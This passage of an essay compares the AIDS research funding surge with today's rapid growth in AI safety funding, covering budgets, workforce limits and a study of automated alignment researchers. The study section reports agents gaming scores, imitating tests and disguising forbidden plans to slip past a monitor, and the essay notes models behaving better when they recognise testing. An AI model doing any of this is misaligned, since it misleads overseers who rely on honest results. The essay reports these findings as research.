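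NIH kept AIDS at about a tenth of its budget for the next two decades, which came to $3 billion a year by 2015, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015). At the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 42 per cent of AIDS proposals won funding in 2012, compared with 18 per cent of its other proposals. A pilot review by NIH staff found that 15 per cent of AIDS grants did not mention HIV or AIDS in the title or abstract, according to *hivaids still deserves funding it gets* (2015). AIDS research had saved many lives by then, but the institute would probably have done more good by moving some of its AIDS money to its other work.

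### Benefits to other fields

AIDS research also helped people with other diseases, so some of the money that did not improve HIV treatment was not wasted. The HIV drug lamivudine became the first antiviral pill for hepatitis B. Scientists studying how HIV enters cells copied and sequenced the gene for CD4, a molecule important to immunology generally.

For *How Has Federal Research on AIDS/HIV Disease Contributed to Other Fields?* (1990), the Office of Technology Assessment surveyed 400 members of the Institute of Medicine to gauge such benefits. The 142 who replied pointed to major contributions in immunology, virology, molecular biology and microbiology. When asked whether AIDS had drained money from other fields, those without AIDS grants tended to say yes and those with them to say no, according to The Scientist's *Government Briefs*. Most of those surveyed did not reply, and it is hard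 for researchers to be impartial about how money is divided between fields.

Some of the largest benefits came much later. NIH set up its Vaccine Research Center in the late 1990s mainly to work on HIV, and in 2020 the centre helped to design Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors who had run HIV vaccine trials also helped to test COVID-19 vaccines. No one could have put a value on these benefits in 1990, and the surge deserves only part of the credit for them, but a calculation that counts only the treatment of 1996 leaves them out.

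### The years before treatment reached poor countries

Most people with HIV lived in countries where almost nobody could afford the new drugs. Nathanson's *Sustaining the Investment in AIDS Research* reports an estimated 30.6 million infections worldwide by the late 1990s. Triple therapy cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination for about $350 a year, and from 2002 large international programmes began to pay for treatment.

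Brazil's national programme treated almost 600,000 people between 1997 and 2014 and saved 1.5 million years of life by the end of that period, according to *Survival benefits of antiretroviral therapy in Brazil*. South Africa did not begin treating patients in public clinics until 2004. *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends* credits its programme with saving 6.15 million years of adult life by 2014, and estimates that prompt action and high uptake could have saved 8.80 million, or 2.65 million more. On the middle estimate above, the new treatment would have had to reach Americans 14 years sooner to save that many additional years of life.

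Delivery mattered in the United States too, and it takes a different kind of spending from the research that can make a drug available sooner. Walensky and colleagues estimated that earlier diagnosis and treatment of everyone with AIDS might have saved another 740,000 years of life, about as much as a four-year speed-up. CDC's *New data show continued decline in AIDS deaths* (1999) reported that the AIDS death rate in 1998 was nearly ten times as high among African Americans as among whites.

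### The vaccine

More than four decades after scientists isolated HIV, there is still no licensed vaccine, although vaccine research had the same urgency, agencies and rapid growth in funding as treatment research. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine thought recent advances justified spending substantially more than the $79 million NIH had spent on HIV vaccines the year before.

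Most successful vaccines imitate an infection that many people survive and then resist. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so researchers had no example of protective immunity to copy. A weakened live virus would be too dangerous, because it might insert itself into cells permanently and recover its strength. The virus also varies enormously, and sugars cover most of the surface protein that antibodies would have to recognise. Some infected people make antibodies that block many strains, but usually only after years. The immunity from a vaccine must also act quickly, because HIV establishes its lasting reservoir within days of infection.

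The first serious vaccine candidates contained gp120, the part of HIV's surface protein that attaches to CD4. In June 1994 Genentech and Chiron each had a gp120 vaccine ready for a large trial, and NIAID had to decide whether to fund the trials. The vaccines produced antibodies that stopped laboratory strains of HIV but not virus taken directly from patients. Soluble CD4 had failed for the same reason. Several volunteers in smaller trials had also become infected. NIAID followed its advisers and decided not to fund the large trials.

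Supporters of the trials argued that only a large trial could show whether the vaccines worked, and that even weak protection might save many lives where HIV was spreading fast. Genentech's vaccine passed to a new company, VaxGen, which raised private money and tested new versions in two trials, both of which failed.

| Trial | Result | Participants | Vaccine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004 | 2003 | About 5,400, mostly gay men in North America | gp120 | No protection |
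| VAX003 | 2003 | About 2,500 people who injected drugs in Bangkok | gp120 | No protection |
| STEP | 2007 | 3,000, mainly in the Americas | HIV genes in a cold virus | No protection, and more infections in some vaccinated men |
| RV144 | 2009 | 16,402 in Thailand | HIV genes in a canarypox virus, then gp120 | 51 infections, against 74 on placebo |
| HVTN 505 | 2013 | About 2,500 in the United States | HIV DNA, then a cold virus | No protection |
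| HVTN 702 | 2020 | About 5,400 in South Africa | New version of the RV144 vaccines | 129 infections, against 123 on placebo |
| Imbokodo | 2021 | About 2,600 women in southern Africa | HIV genes in another cold virus, then surface protein | No significant protection |
| Mosaico | 2023 | About 3,900 men and transgender people in the Americas and Europe | Similar to Imbokodo | No protection |

VaxGen's results suggest that NIAID was right in 1994 to doubt the vaccines, although a trial then might have ended the argument several years earlier. However, the only trial in the table to find a benefit is RV144, which many scientists had opposed as a waste of money, partly because it used a VaxGen vaccine. The reduction in infections, about 31 per cent, was too small for a licence and only just statistically significant. The South African trial, which was meant to improve on RV144, found no benefit.

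The vaccine effort is a useful but imperfect comparison with treatment, because in 1990 NIH spent more than three times as much on therapies as on vaccines, and companies expected to earn less from a vaccine. But NIH's vaccine budget later grew several times over without producing a successful vaccine, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the failure. The chemists who developed drugs to block protease could use methods they had already developed for renin. Vaccine researchers had nothing comparable to start from, so the funding surge came too early for their work.

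### The cure

The search for a cure has gone a little better, and a few people have been cured. The first, Timothy Ray Brown, had leukaemia as well as HIV. In 2007 doctors in Berlin gave him stem cells from a donor whose cells lacked CCR5, the second receptor that most HIV needs. Transplants have since cured HIV in a few other cancer patients. They show that a cure is possible, but they are far too dangerous for most patients, who can stay healthy on pills.

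A cure has to deal with the latent reservoir of infected cells, which look much like healthy ones. Philipson and Jena estimated that a complete cure in 2010 would have been worth another $1.8 trillion. Funders can't use that figure to judge how likely a cure is.

### Lenacapavir and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a vaccine is now lenacapavir, a Gilead drug that disrupts the protein forming the virus's cone-shaped core. One round of injections protects a person for six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected, compared with 16 of 1,068 who took a daily pill. In a second trial, mainly among gay men, 2 of 2,179 recipients became infected. The FDA approved lenacapavir for prevention in June 2025.

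Gilead's chemists developed lenacapavir by building on university research into the viral core, much of which NIH had funded. The drug's one great disadvantage compared with a vaccine is that people have to keep coming back for it. The American price was about $28,000 a year, but generic manufacturers have agreed to supply poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027.

In May 2025 NIH told the two main groups designing HIV vaccines, led by Duke University and Scripps Research, that it would not renew their funding when it ran out in 2026. It said it wanted to concentrate on using existing methods to end the epidemic. It also paused its support for trials of Moderna's HIV vaccine. The closure of American aid programmes had already ended a vaccine project in South Africa. The President's budget for fiscal year 2026 proposed cutting NIH's total budget by about 40 per cent, but Congress refused.

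Fisher (2025), in *The AIDS Crisis Offers a Warning About Trump's Research Cuts*, objects to the administration's policies on moral grounds, saying they reflect a belief that some lives are worth more than others. The practical case for the vaccine cuts is that the failures in the table and the success of lenacapavir both make further spending on vaccines look less valuable than before. The practical case against them is that the Scripps group had recently tested a new approach, which guides the immune system step by step towards antibodies that block many strains. In the first small trial, 35 of 36 people who received the vaccine produced the early immune cells it was designed to stimulate. This is a long way from protecting anyone, and the later steps may fail, but it was among the most promising results the field had produced when NIH decided to stop funding the work.

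## What the case implies for a rapid increase in AI safety funding

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Its funding is now growing about as fast as AIDS research funding grew in the late 1980s. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into measuring risks, building systems that do what people intend, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, is a large part of the field.

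### Funding and people in 2025 and 2026

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

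The table sets these totals beside NIH's AIDS obligations, converted to today's money with US consumer prices, which have roughly tripled since 1986.

| Fiscal year | NIH AIDS obligations, today's prices | Year | Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About $195 million | 2024 | $168 million |
| 1986 | About $405 million | 2025 | $351 million |
| 1987 | About $760 million | 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) |
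| 1988 | About $1.3 billion | | |

By this measure AI safety in 2025 was about where AIDS research was in 1986, and it has since grown faster. The match is partly a coincidence, since one column covers a government agency and the other a single donor. What the main donors gave or expect to give adds up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but these are rough estimates and count some money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving among that research group's supporters.

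Other totals include more than safety research. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. That total covers all its programmes, and even the one on "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls technical alignment "only one part of the puzzle". Counting the whole sum as safety research would be the same mistake as counting the 1992 transfer of institutes to NIH as new AIDS money.

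Some funds for independent research are much smaller. In February, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created (Business Today, 2026). Leading AI developers and philanthropists set up a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. These totals exclude what developers spend on their own safety teams, which may be a great deal.

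AI safety has far more people to build on than AIDS research had in the early 1980s, when Fauci could gather every known investigator in one room. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy and related work. These counts miss many academics and Chinese groups, and include some people at broader institutes who work on other subjects.

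### The calls for urgency

Casper and colleagues, whose agenda drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warn that AI capabilities and revenues are growing faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. They say revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400 per cent in a year. OpenAI likewise says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that alignment research needs to keep pace with AI systems. Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious safety projects.

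AI protesters also demand urgency, but they want something different from what ACT UP wanted. In 1988 ACT UP pressed the FDA to make promising drugs available sooner. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes a statement that the group was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy". Drug companies stood to gain from faster approval. PauseAI wants AI developers to stop building more advanced systems, and the developers would lose by stopping.

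People who write about AI safety activism usually compare it with other movements. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* discusses climate activism, women's suffrage and the abolition of the slave trade, and *Notes from the other existential risk* draws lessons from climate campaigns. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with AIDS activism or AIDS research, so critics have not tested the one made here.

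### The argument in four premises

The AIDS case might seem to support a rapid increase in AI safety funding as follows:

1. Urgency can raise money.
2. The field can absorb the money, by turning it into good research.
3. That research shortens the critical path to safe AI.
4. The results arrive in time to prevent serious harm.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 per cent. In practice each premise can be partly true, so identifying where the argument is weakest is more useful than calculating a combined probability.

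### Raising the money

Urgency raised money for AIDS research, although the budget was already growing quickly when ACT UP began. AI safety funding has also grown without a mass movement. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, while protests have mostly been small.

Manifund (2025), a nonprofit funding platform, estimated that the world was spending 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe. It expected billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety work soon. But money from a few donors is less secure than a budget that Congress renews each year, and some of it would shrink if AI companies lost value.

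Government money may be harder to get for AI safety than it was for AIDS. AI safety has no equivalent of the patients who could tell Congress they would die without a treatment. It also has organised opponents. Transformer reports that a network of political committees supporting pro-AI candidates started with more than $100 million, some of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

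### Absorbing the money

NIH needed about two years to attract enough AIDS proposals and about three to attract good ones, and it was short of staff for longer. AI safety funders could attract enough good proposals sooner. The AI Safety Fund chose one group of grantees from more than 100 applications, and many machine learning researchers already have the technical skills for the work. They can also run some experiments in an afternoon, whereas AIDS researchers often had to wait months for patients' results.

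Grant-makers may again be scarce. Coefficient Giving has roughly 70 staff working on AI safety, or about one for every $14 million it expects to commit this year. NIAID's AIDS division had one for every $13 million in 1988, in today's prices, and its staff were badly overworked. Private grants usually need less supervision than NIAID's contracts did, so a similar ratio may be more manageable now. Several newer donors seem to have far fewer staff relative to their funding.

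Manifund complains that grants are slow and restrictive, and that donors base them on a project's costs instead of its value. It also mentions "funder chicken", presumably meaning that each donor waits for another to pay. Donors could fix these problems faster than NIH could lift a federal hiring limit.

Experienced supervisors will take longer to find because the field is young. The experienced safety researchers Anthropic recently recruited for a study had worked in the field for an average of only 2.5 years. The number of supervisors in 2028 depends largely on who is already doing safety research, unless AI systems can do some of the work.

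### Whether automated researchers loosen the limit on people

The study that recruited those researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is the best test so far of whether AI can take over some alignment research. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

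For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to improve a small, publicly available model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the model. A monitor, also running Claude, rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

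The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closed 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three tests, it scored 43 per cent. If it made no progress on one of them, it scored zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on a single test. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

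For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. After training, the small models also scored better on Petri, an automated auditing tool designed to provoke misconduct in conversations of one, three or five turns. This held for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

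Twenty-eight researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

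The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and chance alone makes the best of many noisy scores look too good. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and six researchers closed 20 per cent, which makes the agents' advantage look especially large because the second figure is the average of the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

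The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own. That suggests the number of available researchers may become less of a limit on this kind of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a similar experiment on training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers there too. But a company that sells AI agents ran these studies, so independent replications would be valuable.

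Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The audit covered only the same ten failures, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace Anthropic's whole alignment process.

The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but the researchers expect a more determined agent to be harder to catch.

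People still chose the failures and the tests. Much of alignment research has no good test, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating that part could be dangerous even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. They focus on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. If people reward an agent for work that looks right to them, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they can't see.

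They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times, but if they share the same blind spot, all five will miss it once in ten. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, so many studies by these agents could make people far too confident.

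Automation therefore makes it easier to absorb funding where success is easy to measure. Elsewhere, it may increase the need for skilled people to design tests and check many more results.

### Shortening the critical path

AIDS treatment research had an unusually clear target. HIV was a single identified virus with known enzymes, and drug companies had learned from work on renin how to block one of them. AI safety research has a less stable target, because developers release new systems every year and a method that works on one may fail on the next. Nobody can yet list the steps needed to make a very advanced AI system safe, so nobody can predict which step will be finished last.

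Some parts of AI safety look more like the HIV treatment effort and others more like the HIV vaccine effort, where decades of funding produced no licensed product. Researchers can measure jailbreaks and deception under test conditions, and they have methods that reduce both. But no one has yet safely controlled a system much more capable than people, so researchers have no example to work from, just as vaccine researchers had no natural immunity to copy. More money could easily help with the measurable problems and still leave this hardest one unsolved.

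AI safety also lacks a measure as good as the viral-load test, which showed within weeks whether an HIV drug was working. AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Casper and colleagues call this a major challenge to safety testing in practice. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

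The scores in Chen's study are surrogate markers, like the CD4 counts that AZT raised in Concorde without helping patients live longer. A training method could similarly improve every test score and leave the model just as dangerous in real use. The agents couldn't train directly for the hidden test or the Petri audits, which reduces this risk, but both are still surrogates. Researchers eventually checked HIV markers against deaths. Checking AI safety scores the same way would mean waiting for serious accidents, which nobody wants to do. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* similarly notes that donors get little feedback on their strategies when the harm lies in the future.

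Commercial incentives are also weaker for AI safety than they were for HIV drugs. Roche, Merck and Abbott expected to earn money from the treatment itself, so they paid for most of its development. AI developers profit from some safety work. Casper and colleagues report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, which gives companies a reason to prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Companies have less reason to fund research on rare disasters that would mostly harm other people. Grants are more likely to add something to that research than to work on problems that customers already complain about.

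Research can also succeed without changing what developers do. Casper and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. A similar gap between research and use led to many deaths in South Africa, where the government delayed providing HIV treatment. In AI, the gap is a particular problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can often remove their safeguards.

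AI has a large advantage at this stage because a developer that decides to use a safety method can apply it to every copy of a model at little cost, whereas HIV treatment needed clinics and a lifelong supply of pills.

### Arriving in time

HIV treatment was worth having whenever it came. If it had come a year later, tens of thousands more Americans would have died, but it would still have saved people who lived to receive it. Similarly, better protection against many AI harms, such as fraud, cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, would help even if it came late, because those harms recur.

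Some possible harms from AI could not be remedied afterwards. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers in most sciences correct their mistakes by trying again, but a wrong conclusion about alignment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. If that system escaped human control, a safety method developed a year later might be useless. Early results are therefore more valuable than they were for HIV, and funding that came slightly too late could achieve nothing.

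Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at most intellectual work range from a few years to several decades. The surge in AIDS funding came about five to ten years before the treatment it helped to produce. At that pace, grants made in 2027 would produce results between 2032 and 2037. If highly dangerous systems arrived in 2029, only work that was nearly ready could help, such as better tests and wider use of existing methods. If they arrived in the 2040s, there would be time to train researchers and pursue ideas that seem unpromising today.

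Automated research could shorten the time needed to make AI safe, but it could also shorten the time available, because developers use AI to build more capable systems too. If it halved both, a safety effort that was going to finish too late would still do so. Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since capability is easier to measure.

Safety work can also make AI products more reliable and so encourage companies to deploy them sooner, a risk that had no real counterpart in AIDS research. Earlier deployment may be fine if the products really are safer, but it could do harm if the research fixed only the faults that customers notice.

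### A tenfold increase over three years

Suppose donors and governments together raised AI safety spending from $1 billion in 2026 to $10 billion in 2029, which is about what nonprofits now spend on climate change each year, by Manifund's estimate. Spending would have to grow tenfold in three years, or by a factor of about 2.15 each year. NIH's AIDS spending grew more slowly, about sevenfold in the first three years of the surge.

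The table below rests on four assumptions:

- Spending grows at the same rate each year.
- Funders need one member of staff for every $13 million, NIAID's ratio in 1988 at today's prices.
- Half the money pays for people, at $400,000 each per year including overheads. The rest pays for computing, security and other costs.
- Without the increase, the workforce would grow by 40 per cent a year, its approximate rate from 2022 to 2025.

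| Year | Spending | Grant-making staff needed | People the money could employ | People at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 billion | 77 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2027 | $2.2 billion | 166 | 2,700 | 1,750 |
| 2028 | $4.6 billion | 357 | 5,800 | 2,450 |
| 2029 | $10.0 billion | 769 | 12,500 | 3,430 |

Funders could afford the grant-making staff. Even at $300,000 each, 769 of them would cost $231 million, or 2.3 per cent of spending in 2029. But funders would have to hire them before the money arrived, which NIH failed to do.

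Supervision is a tighter limit. If people need two years in the field before they can supervise others, and nobody leaves, there would be about 1.4 newcomers per experienced person in 2027 and 3.6 in 2028. Many good researchers don't want to supervise, so the others would each have to supervise more people than that. If the limit were two newcomers per experienced person, the workforce could triple every two years, and a tenfold increase would take a little over four years, about as long as NIH's AIDS budget took to grow tenfold.

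Many early proposals would probably be weak. If their quality again took three years to catch up, counting from the start of 2027, all $16.8 billion would be spent before then. That is probably too pessimistic, because AI experiments are quicker and funding has been growing fast since 2025. If the three years began in 2025, only the $2.2 billion for 2027 would be spent before quality caught up. Private donors can also save money until better proposals arrive, whereas NIH had to commit most of its budget within the year.

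The next table gives one way to divide the 2027 money. The amounts are judgements, and they favour work that has to come early or that companies are unlikely to fund.

| Item | 2027 budget ($ million) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grant-making staff and outside reviewers | 50 | NIH's shortage of staff delayed everything else |
| Fellowships and pay for supervisors | 300 | NIH spent almost nothing on training in 1987 |
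| Tests that models can't easily recognise, and secure access for outside researchers | 500 | AI safety has no equivalent of the viral-load test |
| New teams working on unproven ideas | 300 | A small NIAID grant helped to start the work that led to ritonavir |
| Automated research, with independent checks | 300 | It can use money quickly where success is measurable |
| Expansion of groups with good results | 400 | They already have supervisors |
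| Reserve | 300 | Later proposals may be better |

The NIAID grant to Abbott would be worth about $9 million today, so $300 million could fund more than 30 teams on that scale. Funders should expect most to fail. Large permanent programmes should come later, because NIH was still trying to merge its trials networks ten years after it began building them.

Funders could watch for several signs that the increase was going too fast:

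- Each grant-maker handles much more than $13 million a year, or applicants wait longer for decisions.
- Reviewers' scores for funded proposals fall for two years in a row.
- Methods improve test scores but fail on new models or in independent replications.
- Test results keep improving while serious incidents become more common, even after allowing for wider use of AI.
- Developers don't adopt methods that work.
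- A growing share of the money goes to projects that have simply relabelled themselves as AI safety.

If grant-makers or supervisors were overloaded, funders could hold spending at its current level for a year while they hired and trained more people. If the tests stopped predicting how models behave in real use, funders should move money from new training methods to better tests. If developers ignored methods that worked, more research wouldn't help much, and the money would do more good supporting independent inspections and the rules that require them.
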